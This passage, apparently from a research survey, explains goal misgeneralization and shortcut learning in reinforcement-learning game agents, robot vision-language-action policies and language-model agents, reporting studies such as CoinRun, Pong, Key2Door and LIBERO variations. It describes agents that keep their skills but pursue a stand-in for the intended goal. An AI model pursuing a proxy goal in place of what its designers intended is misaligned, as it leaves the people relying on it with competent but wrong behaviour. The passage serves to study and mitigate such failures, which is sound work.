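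Oh and Lee then masked objects in the videos. People changed their decisions when the masked object had caused the danger, but not when it was irrelevant. The models changed theirs about equally often in both cases.

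## Game agents that learned a stand-in for the goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error instead of from recordings of an expert. It tries actions in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The designers decide what earns the reward, but the agent can learn to pursue something that only happened to coincide with it in training. Researchers often study this in video games, where they can generate thousands of levels and then move a single object to test what the agent learned.

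### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used Procgen, a collection of arcade games with randomly generated levels, so that agents cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents saw only the picture on the screen and learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.

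For the test, the group put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The result was consistent across ten training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as the network's starting weights.

The agents kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous, because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can reach much worse situations than an incompetent one.

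To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. Either it is heading for some goal *R*, or it is a "device" *d* that follows a fixed rule with no goal:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)
p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d).

The sums run over all possible goals and all possible devices, and η is how plausible each one was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the test but p_agent is larger on average than p_device. In a small grid world, one policy reliably walked to where the goal had been during training, and the formula gave a 99.99% probability that it was goal-directed. For a policy that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was 6.7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so the group judged the CoinRun agents by watching where they went.

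The group then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and went to the end, and higher percentages reduced it further. For comparison, the group calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even agents that had never seen a misplaced coin in training missed it somewhat less often than that, so the coin had some influence on their behavior.

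### Why a few exceptions may not be enough

A developer cannot count on 2% being enough in another game. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose the total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which the stand-in goal and the intended goal call for different behaviour. A policy that pursues the stand-in perfectly loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. In practice, training falls short of the best possible average by some small amount ε. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with a policy that pursues the stand-in goal everywhere.

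For example, if the coin is out of place in 1% of levels and training gets within 2% of the best score, an agent that ignores the coin can still reach that score. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which goal the network learns more easily, and in CoinRun a loss in 2% of levels was evidently enough to affect what the agents learned.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret instead of average reward. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the difference between the best achievable reward there and the reward that π gets:

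G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where *V* is the expected reward and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary, usually another program, keeps choosing the levels in which the current policy has the most regret. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary gives it level after level with the coin out of place, and the loss no longer shrinks in proportion to α. They prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of the levels.

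In experiments with grid mazes, existing regret-based methods misgeneralized less than training on randomly drawn levels did, but they did not always find a policy that avoids misgeneralizing. Unlike ordinary domain randomization, these methods don't require designers to know in advance that the coin's position matters. But the level generator must be able to place the coin elsewhere, and the reward must still be correct when it does.

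### Corners, keys and walls

Langosco and colleagues also used a Procgen maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. The original game puts the cheese in a random place. They trained agents with the cheese always in the top right corner, and these agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

The group then let the cheese's position vary within a square region in the corner and enlarged the region from one training run to the next. The agents did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. An imperfect correlation can therefore still mislead an agent. The CoinRun agents probably needed fewer exceptions to the correlation because a misplaced coin could be anywhere in the level, whereas going to the corner of the maze still brought the mouse close to the cheese most of the time.

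In another game, agents had to collect keys to open chests, and they earned a reward for each chest they opened. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting a key was nearly always worthwhile. In the test the ratio was reversed and half of the keys were useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many they were carrying.

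PPO trains an actor network, which chooses actions, together with a critic network, which estimates how much reward is still to come. To see what the critic had learned in CoinRun, the group showed it 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than at the beginning or in the middle, and the coin made no significant difference.

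The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, although both had trained on the same rewards. A developer who had inspected only the critic would have wrongly predicted where the agent would go.

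### A yellow gem or a red line

To test whether agents would follow colour or shape, Langosco and colleagues trained them to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. The test mazes instead contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agents went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line was in the way. The training reward did not favour either choice, because the target had always been both yellow and a line. The result counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agents to find lines.

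Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reran the original code and found that the test, which seemed to show that such agents generalize by colour, had hidden confounds of its own. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. This made the line disappear about half of the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time, so an agent with no preference would have found the gem more often. The gem was also a slightly different shade of yellow from the line.

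Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, so that an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

The researchers first trained 100 agents, which differed only in their random seed, to find a yellow line. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels, each with a line and a gem. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated reaching an object first in 80% of levels as a full preference. When the line was red and the gem yellow, most agents strongly preferred the gem, although several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line. A general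 preference for colour over shape cannot explain this difference, because the gem was the only yellow object in both tests.

This happens because the network receives the picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green with no blue, so on a black background the objects appear as follows.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | visible | visible |
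| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

An agent can find the yellow line through either the red or the green colour channel and earn the same reward. Suppose it uses the green channel. If it has to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it cannot see the line, so it goes to the gem and seems to be choosing by colour. If the line is green instead, the agent can see both objects, but the line looks exactly as it did in training, so the agent goes to the line and seems to be choosing by shape. An agent that uses the red channel goes to the red line in the first case and the yellow gem in the second.

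To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines became much more alike, which suggests the textured backgrounds had caused the earlier difference. Given a choice between a red line and a green one, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Their preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The channel therefore seems to be the main cause but not the only one. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

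They also trained 512 agents to find a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested each with 11 pairs of objects. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines in a single pure colour. The agents differed only in their random seed, so a developer who trains just one could get an unusual agent without knowing it. This is a reason to train several.

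Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their mazes may be too simple for agents to learn a meaningful idea of shape. Real photographs also rarely contain colours that appear in only one channel. But their study undermines the simple interpretation of the 89% result.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Agents playing the video game Pong were misled by a correlation that nobody had deliberately introduced. In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the game controls the opponent. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found the problem using agents whose decisions a person can read. Each agent receives a list of the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as distance, and uses a decision tree to choose its action.

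In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This led the group to examine the opponent, and they found that the game makes its paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide. Like the brake light in causal confusion, the paddle's position is an effect of what matters, which here is the ball's position.

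Delfosse and colleagues then hid the opponent while it kept playing. Both the readable agents and ordinary neural networks that learn from the screen went from winning easily to the level of random play. However, the agents had never seen a screen without the opponent's paddle in training, so the unfamiliar picture itself could have confused them.

A better test leaves the opponent's paddle visible and changes how it moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) introduces HackAtari, a tool that alters Atari games by overwriting values in their memory, since the source code is not public. In its "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, so its paddle no longer shows where the ball is while the ball travels toward the agent.

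Most of HackAtari's changes simplify a game, and human players handle the simplified version at least as well as the original. If an agent does much worse on the simplified version, it was probably relying on something that the change removed.

Importance maps, a common check that highlights the parts of the screen that influence an agent's decision, would have missed the problem. The maps that Delfosse and colleagues produced highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a sensible player. This showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but not what the agent used it for. After testing agents against both the hidden and the lazy opponent, the researchers questioned how faithfully such maps reflect an agent's reasons.

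The readable agents were easy to correct. The group removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained, and the new agents could play with the opponent visible or hidden. They scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, and the agents that could use the opponent's position scored 17.2, so the ordinary score did not distinguish them. Adding a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the opponent.

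### Policy confounding

In Pong, the correlation comes from a rule of the game, but an agent can also create one through its own routine. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. Early in training, an agent tries many routes. Once it settles on one, features that predicted little before begin to predict what will happen next.

The main example is a small grid called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, and it has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. Its reward is 1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. It can always see its location and can remember what it saw earlier.

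If the signal is green, a trained agent moves up and follows the upper row to the green goal. If the signal is purple, it moves down and follows the lower row. Once it does this every time, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because being in the upper row means the signal was green.

Suppose the two signals are equally common, and the agent takes its usual turning for each signal with probability *p* and stays in that row. Then a fraction *p* of its trips along the upper row follow a green signal. At the start of training *p* is 1/2, so the row is uncorrelated with the signal. By the end *p* is close to 1, so the row almost perfectly predicts the signal, even though the maze hasn't changed.

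For the general definition, let Φ(s) be the part of the situation *s* that the agent takes into account, such as its location. The policy π confounds Φ if, for some situation and action *a*,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same kind of difference appears in predictions of what the agent will observe next. The left side is the reward in the situations to which the policy leads. The right side covers every situation with the same Φ(s), including those that the policy never visits. At the green goal, the left side is 1, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. If somebody simply put the agent there, the reward could be 1 or −1.

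### Off the usual route

Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice halfway along the maze to push agents off their routes. The ice makes an agent in either row slide into the other. An agent that relied only on its location would then go to the wrong goal every time. The new routes were also possible in the original maze, so the test measures only whether the agent can cope with a path it does not usually take.

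The PPO agents' scores on the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the agents settled into their routine. To find out why, the group switched the remembered signal from green to purple and measured how much the agent's choices changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch strongly affected choices at the end of the upper row, where the agent has to decide which way to go. By 100,000 steps, it had no effect there and mattered only at the start. The agents had learned to use the signal near the goal and then stopped using it.

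The same pattern appeared in two other grids. In Diversion, the usual route stays in the top row, so the agent learns to ignore the number that tells it which row it is in. It fails when a sign forces it into the bottom row. In Key2Door, the agent has to fetch a key from one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. In training it always starts near the key, so it already has the key when it approaches the door. When the test starts it near the door without the key, it still tries to open the door.

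Agents trained with deep Q-networks (DQN), an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action, did well in all three tests. They learn from a store of past experience, including routes from earlier in training, whereas PPO learns only from what the current policy has just done. In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN did well when it stored the last 100,000 experiences but got worse when it stored only the last 10,000, because the early routes had dropped out. Letting the agent keep choosing 10% of its actions at random solved this.

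For PPO, the group replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones. This prevented the decline in the Frozen T-Maze and helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door. Random actions can be dangerous outside a simulator, and enough of them change which policy is best. For example, a route along the edge of a cliff is no longer sensible for an agent that often moves at random.

### Weighting the rare cases

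Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, identified another remedy in a calculation that many algorithms already include. Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO make an action more or less likely according to a weight. The simplest weight is the Q-value, *Q*, the reward that the agent can expect after taking the action. Most algorithms instead use the advantage, which subtracts the average value *V* of the situation as the agent represents it:

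A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)).

Programmers use the advantage mainly because it makes learning less noisy. Suau shows that it also gives less weight to common cases and more to rare ones. It equals

(1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃),

where *P* is how often this combination of situation and action occurs among all those that look the same to the agent, and *Q̃* is the average Q-value of the others.

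Suau calculated the numbers for a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key. The table gives the weights for an agent that considers only its location, when it moves right, towards the door, from the last location before the door.

| Chance of choosing the best action | Visits with the key | Q-value with key | Q-value without key | Advantage with key | Advantage without key |
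|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 1 | 0 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 1 | 0 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 | 0 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q-values, every visit with the key makes moving right more likely, and a visit without it has no effect. The agent can therefore learn to move right at that location whether or not it has the key. With advantages, visits with the key soon have almost no effect, while each rare visit without it makes moving right much less likely. The first row may also explain why random actions did not help in Key2Door. Because of where it starts, even an agent that moves at random has the key on 83% of its visits.

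Averaged over unlimited experience, weighting by Q-values and weighting by advantages change the policy in the same way. In practice they differ because an agent learns from small batches, and it may have the key on every visit in a batch. Larger batches are therefore another possible remedy. In the experiments, PPO agents trained on Q-values did badly off their usual routes in all three grids, while those trained on advantages did well.

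But PPO had failed in 2023 even though it used advantages. Suau suspected the cause was a standard setting that rescales the advantages in each batch to a common range, which cancels the extra weight of rare cases. In Key2Door, agents trained with rescaling failed the test. Developers have little reason to suspect this setting. Delfosse and colleagues, for example, kept it on for their Atari agents because it seemed only to help learning.

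| Remedy | Frozen T-Maze | Key2Door | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with a large store of experience | worked | worked | worked |
| PPO with 20% random actions | worked | failed | helped |
| PPO on Q-values with larger batches | little effect | helped | helped |
| PPO on advantages without rescaling | worked | worked | worked |

Suau makes only modest claims for the advantage. The mathematics assumes that the agent estimates *Q* from complete information about each situation, as it does when it adds up the rewards it actually received. The three grids are very simple, and the researchers designed them to bring out policy confounding, so the results don't show how much the advantage helps in a complex environment.

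### Planted and accidental correlations

Suau and colleagues say that Langosco and colleagues, unlike them, put misleading features into the training environment on purpose. That is true of the maze, where Langosco's group moved the cheese to the corner, but less true of CoinRun. The game's designers had already created the correlation, without meaning to mislead anyone, by putting the coin at the end of every level. Langosco's group only had to move the coin for the test.

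When researchers plant a correlation, they know which feature to vary and can measure how many exceptions an agent needs, but they cannot learn how often equally strong correlations arise by accident. One did in Pong, where the correlation of 0.996 is almost as strong as a planted one. Pong belongs to the most widely used set of test games in reinforcement learning, yet Delfosse and colleagues were apparently the first to report the problem. It is hard to estimate from this one discovery how many others remain, because researchers find such correlations only where they look for them.

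The grids that Suau and colleagues built fall somewhere in between. Their layout ensured that the agent's routine would create a correlation that nobody had written in. Suau and colleagues also cite more natural examples from earlier studies of standard benchmarks. Some game agents had used the timer or the clouds in the background to track their progress. Others scored well on Atari games by memorising a sequence of actions, which works because the games always unfold in the same way. Simulated robots that moved well could fail when they started from a posture they would not normally get into. The group attributes all of these results to policy confounding, but it did so after the fact, and the original studies suggested various other explanations.

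The failure rates are harder to generalize than the mechanism. A test that moves the coin breaks the correlation in every level, so it shows what an agent depends on, not how often it would fail in normal use. In unmodified Pong, for example, the opponent always follows the ball, so an agent that watches the opponent's paddle can keep winning.

A planted correlation is also easier to fix. Moving 2% of the coins is simple for someone who already suspects that the coin's position is the problem, and the Pong group had to discover that the opponent's paddle mattered before deleting it. Searching for levels with high regret does not require such knowledge, but it would have exposed the Pong shortcut only if the simulator could already vary how the opponent moves. The original game had no such setting, so researchers had to overwrite its memory to create one.

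## Robot policies trained on pooled demonstrations

Robotics researchers can create a spurious correlation just by combining their recordings. Robots that handle objects mostly learn by imitation, like the driving systems described earlier. A person guides a robot arm through a task, such as putting a spoon on a towel, while cameras film the scene and a computer logs the movements. These demonstrations are slow to collect, so laboratories pool them. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection, contains more than a million demonstrations.

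A generalist robot policy is a single network that learns many tasks from pooled demonstrations. Most are vision-language-action models. Their developers start with a network that already relates pictures to text and train it to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

Suppose one laboratory's robot picks up cans from a wooden table, filmed from the left, and another's puts spoons on towels on a white table, filmed from above. In the pooled data, the table and the camera angle are enough to identify the task, so a network can make the right movements without using the instruction, even though neither laboratory did anything wrong.

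In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to test three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment. They told the policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the pooled sub-datasets. All three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke, a task that occurs only in another sub-dataset.

### Little variety and little overlap

Xing and colleagues blame two properties of the pool: little variety within each sub-dataset, and large differences between sub-datasets. To measure them, they took the first image of each episode in 27 sub-datasets and used two vision networks to convert it into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers. The diversity of a sub-dataset is

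1 / E[exp(−t‖x − x′‖²)],

where *x* and *x′* are two images drawn from it at random and E is the average over all such pairs. If all the images are identical, the score is 1, and it rises as they spread out. The constant *t* determines how close two images must be to count as similar. With *t* = 20, a pair at a squared distance of 0.01 adds 0.82 to the average, and a pair at 0.5 adds almost nothing. The disparity between sub-datasets uses the same formula, with *x* and *x′* from different sub-datasets.

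Every sub-dataset was far less diverse than the collections developers use to train vision models. Even DROID, a recent robot dataset meant to be diverse, scored several orders of magnitude lower. The exponential exaggerates such gaps, but the task counts also show how separate the sub-datasets are, since only 165 of 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one.

The instructions varied less than the images, since most laboratories have their robots pick things up, put them down, or open and close them. The researchers suspect this is why policies rely on the images, because networks tend to learn widely varying features early in training.

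### How strongly the camera predicts the task

To show why variety and overlap matter, Xing and colleagues measure the link between the intended feature *u*, such as the instruction, and the cue *v*, such as the camera angle. They use normalised mutual information,

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)],

where *I* is the information the two share and *H* is entropy, the amount of variety in each, both in bits. The result is 0 if *u* and *v* are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large sub-datasets with nothing in common, it equals

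4 / (C + 4),

where *C* adds up the entropies of *u* and *v* within each sub-dataset.

If each laboratory records one task from one angle, *C* is 0 and the link is 1. If each records every combination of four tasks and four angles, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so *C* is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. The angle still identifies the laboratory, but a policy has to use the instruction to choose among that laboratory's four tasks.

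Sharing a task between laboratories also weakens the link between camera angle and task. If each laboratory has one angle and one task of its own but devotes half of its episodes to a third task that both record, the link falls from 1 to 0.4, because the third task appears with both angles.

The formula assumes that tasks and angles vary independently within each sub-dataset, which is not always true. In one sub-dataset from Berkeley, people moving around changed the background when the task changed. In another, from Carnegie Mellon, each scene had its own tasks. Such a sub-dataset behaves like several smaller ones.

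### Experiments with two cameras

Xing and colleagues tested the theory in LIBERO, the simulated benchmark where most of the policies Jain's group tested scored above 90%. They built pairs of sub-datasets, each with its own range of camera angles and its own object positions, and tested policies with the camera angles swapped within each pair. They used three kinds of policy: one without language input, a small vision-language-action model, and π0, a larger one pretrained on big robot datasets.

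All three models relied less on the camera angle when the angles within each sub-dataset varied more or the two ranges were closer together. Some went from never succeeding in the swapped test to succeeding at least sometimes. They stopped doing the wrong task before they learned to do the right one, so a model can make progress while its success rate is still zero. More object positions helped the two models with language input but not the one without.

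More variety can also worsen results. When the group raised the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle, the small model's success in the swapped test fell to zero. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) likewise notes that more data reduces shortcuts only if it adds the relevant variation.

The group then trained π0 further on a real robot arm with two cameras. One object and its instruction were always paired with the first camera, and another object and instruction with the second. When the researchers gave the second instruction while using the first camera, the robot tended to carry out the first instruction. As one remedy, they tried adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. They also tried using an image generator to redraw every picture from the other camera's position, which needed no new recordings.

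| Training data | Tendency to do the wrong task (0 to 1) | Success with swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object worked better, though it also gave the policy more real demonstrations to learn from. Demonstrations with it reduced confusion between the other two objects. More recordings of the original kind would have preserved the correlation.

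A second method for existing data cuts objects out of one sub-dataset's images and pastes them into another's, so that no object appears in only one scene. This lowered the tendency to do the wrong task from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation, with a simplified version of the method.

These experiments used small datasets with planted correlations. Xing and colleagues did not identify which cues large policies learn from all of Open X-Embodiment or test their remedies at that scale.

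### Mixing real and generated video

Generated images can lose information that a robot needs, for example by blurring the edge of a cloth it has to grasp. Tong and colleagues therefore studied how much generated video to add. Their generator starts from a real demonstration. An image editor changes the first frame's background or lighting, and the generator extends the change to the rest of the video and every camera view. Outlines from the original frames keep the arm and the objects in place, so the recorded movements should still match the new video.

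The group trained π0 to fold clothes with 200 real demonstrations and increasing amounts of generated video. They measured how far its predicted movements were from the recorded ones in both familiar and visually changed scenes. They also calculated a signal-to-noise ratio to choose a mixture before training. A vision network converts each image into a vector, and the ratio is the vectors' mean along their direction of greatest variation divided by their standard deviation along it.

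| Real to generated | Signal-to-noise ratio | Error in familiar scenes | Error in changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generated video | 0.142 | 0.0021 | 0.0700 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.217 | 0.0036 | 0.0010 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.164 | 0.0034 | 0.0010 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.010 | 0.0037 | 0.0242 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.059 | 0.0037 | 0.0015 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.145 | 0.0048 | 0.0018 |

Even an equal amount of generated video cut the error in changed scenes by almost 99%, but it raised the error in familiar ones by about 70%. At 1 to 3, much of the benefit disappeared, and at 1 to 4 most of it returned. The signal-to-noise ratio was lowest for the worst mixture, 1 to 3, but it was higher at 1 to 5 than at 1 to 4, even though the policy did better at 1 to 4. The group reports a single result per mixture, so the dip at 1 to 3 could be due to chance in one training run.

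On a real robot, the group compared policies trained only on real data with policies trained on their chosen mixture. With an unfamiliar background, π0's success at picking up a toy rose from 5% to 85%. In the familiar setting, it rose from 40% to 70%, despite the larger prediction errors the group had measured for clothes folding. Each figure comes from 20 trials. Because the group did not try other mixtures on the robot, the trials support adding generated video but not the group's method of choosing how much to add.

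Tong and colleagues also warn that flaws in generated video can introduce new spurious correlations. If a generator consistently draws one kind of object with a smudge, a policy can learn to rely on the smudge.

Generators of camera views also differ in quality. In *InfiNoVA* (2026), a policy trained with one camera position succeeded in about 65% of trials from that position and 7.5% from random positions. Training on generated views raised the success rate from random positions to 40.5%, but views from an earlier generator made almost no difference.

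### Changing one thing at a time

LIBERO's standard test cannot reveal most of these shortcuts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks have the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals as the training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts that are hard to see. The test tasks are therefore like the held-out episodes from the same building in the earlier example of the light on the wall.

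*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) created a harder test from 10,030 variations of the LIBERO tasks and ran ten models on it. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) later ran six newer models on the same variations. The table gives averages of the published success rates.

| What changed | Ten earlier models | Six newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91% | 97% |
| Position or angle of the outside camera | 26% | 58% |
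| Starting position of the robot arm | 27% | 60% |
| Noise or blur in the images | 49% | 82% |
| Extra objects or a moved target | 59% | 80% |
| Wording of the instruction | 63% | 84% |
| Lighting | 67% | 95% |
| Background | 72% | 88% |

Moving the camera or the arm did the most damage in both groups. Changes in lighting and background generally did much less.

This order depends on the training data and on the robot's other sensors. In Tong and colleagues' real-world trials, before they added generated video, a new background was far more harmful than new lighting. Those policies had learned from only 200 demonstrations with similar backgrounds. A second camera on the robot's wrist helps when the outside camera moves. In Fei and colleagues' tests, a model called OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 56% of the camera variations with a wrist camera and 10% without one.

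A failure after the camera moves does not prove that a policy used the camera angle to identify the task. Any policy has to convert positions in the image into arm movements, and one trained with a fixed camera may have learned to do this only for that camera position. It could recognise the right object and still miss it. A robot competently doing the wrong thing, as in the two-camera experiment, is better evidence of a shortcut.

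Zhou and colleagues found that robots reached for the place where the target object had been in training, even after the researchers had moved, replaced or removed it. In one test, success fell to zero for π0 and an older model, OpenVLA, once the object had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator. The newer π0.5 tolerated about twice that distance.

### Whether the policies use the instruction

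A small drop in success after an instruction is reworded is ambiguous, because rewording does not affect a policy that ignores instructions. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore removed the instructions altogether in *When Vision Overrides Language*. On LIBERO tasks that involve different objects, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 98.2% of the time without an instruction and 98.4% with one. On another set of ten tasks, all in the same scene, removing the instruction cut its success from 97.9% to 10.0%, about what guessing would give. The model had learned to use the instruction where the scene did not reveal the task, which supports the idea that the training data caused it to ignore instructions elsewhere. *LangForce* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that never received instructions, even in training, which succeeded on 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8%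 for the normal version.

But policies normally receive an instruction, so removing it also creates an unfamiliar input, just as hiding the opponent does in Pong. Fang and colleagues ran a better test by giving new, feasible instructions in the familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT followed the new instruction in 0.4% of trials and carried out the original training task in 78.6%. The figures for π0.5 were 13.2% and 60.9%. When the researchers also removed the original task's object from one set of scenes, the average success of three models on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%.

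A policy can also use the instruction and still rely on a shortcut. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the scenes the same, asked six models for a different object, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Three models went to the location used in the scene's original task. The other three, π0, π0.5 and a variant of π0, mostly went to where the requested object had been in training, even though it was now somewhere else. These three linked the object's name to a location instead of using the image to locate the object.

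Zhang and colleagues then examined the internals of π0.5. Its internal links between the object's name and the image did follow the object when it moved, so the network could locate it. The instruction influences the robot's movements both directly and through the image, where the name picks out a region. The group blocked each pathway in turn, a form of ablation.

| Pathway blocked | Reached the moved object, out of 200 |
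|---|---|
| Neither | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |

The direct pathway evidently pulled the arm back to the object's old position. In the original scenes, the robot reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes even with this pathway blocked, because both pathways led to the same place. Strengthening the other pathway and suppressing the direct one while the robot acted raised success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining.

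Individual words can also trigger fixed movements. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) rearranged red and blue objects and gave instructions that named either a position or a colour. The model GR00T-N1.6 followed every instruction about position but only 5% of those about colour, where guessing would give 50%. The word "red" made the arm move down regardless of where the red object was.

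### Newer models and remaining weaknesses

Newer models do much better on the LIBERO variations. *Faster-WAM* (2026) lists overall success rates of 53.6% for π0 and 85.7% for π0.5. With a moved camera, π0 succeeded 13.8% of the time and π0.5 75.4%. With a different starting position of the arm, the rates were 6.0% and 77.5%. According to Xing and colleagues, the training data for π0.5 largely leaves out Open X-Embodiment in favour of more carefully controlled recordings. This fits their theory, but the two models also differ in other ways. *Bridge-WA* (2026) reached 88.7% without training on any of the variations.

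The standard LIBERO score still gives little indication of which model to trust. Wang and colleagues tested six models, and all scored between 96.5% and 98.1% on it. The top scorer, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, succeeded only 40% of the time when the camera moved. In a separate test with reworded instructions, the six models scored between 51% and 82%.

Developers can also train on the variations. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised its success rate with a moved camera from 55.6% to 92.8%. When the arm started in a different position, the success rate rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Changing the policy's design can also help it handle a moved camera. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) tested unfamiliar camera positions in another simulator. π0.5's success rate fell by 16 percentage points, while that of a policy designed for varying camera arrangements fell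 by less than one.

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's hardware and set-up, in eleven ways and at five levels of severity. Average success fell from 93% to 77% at the middle level and 51% at the highest. Moving the outside camera was again the most harmful change. False readings of the arm's position made almost no difference, which suggests that the policies located the arm from camera images.

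The group also tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on the LIBERO-Plus variations. It did better than the original when the outside camera moved or turned, but no better when the arm carried out each command at a slightly wrong angle. That fault leaves the camera image unchanged until the arm moves, and the varied demonstrations had not included it. The fault barely affected another model, X-VLA, which succeeded in 96.8% of trials with it and 97.6% without it. X-VLA specifies where the hand should end up instead of how far it should move, which probably lets it correct the remaining error at each step.

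## Language-model agents that respond to surface cues

A language model becomes an agent when a program carries out some of what it writes, for example by running a web search and adding the results to the model's input. Developers increasingly train these agents by reinforcement learning. Like the game agents, they can learn shortcuts, but the cues they rely on are mostly words.

### Training with tools and an automatic score

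A training task consists of a question or instruction, some tools and a scorer, which is a program or another language model that checks the result. In a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each task several times. If attempt *i* earns the reward rᵢ, and all the attempts at that task have an average of r̄ and a standard deviation of σ, the attempt gets a weight of

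Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ.

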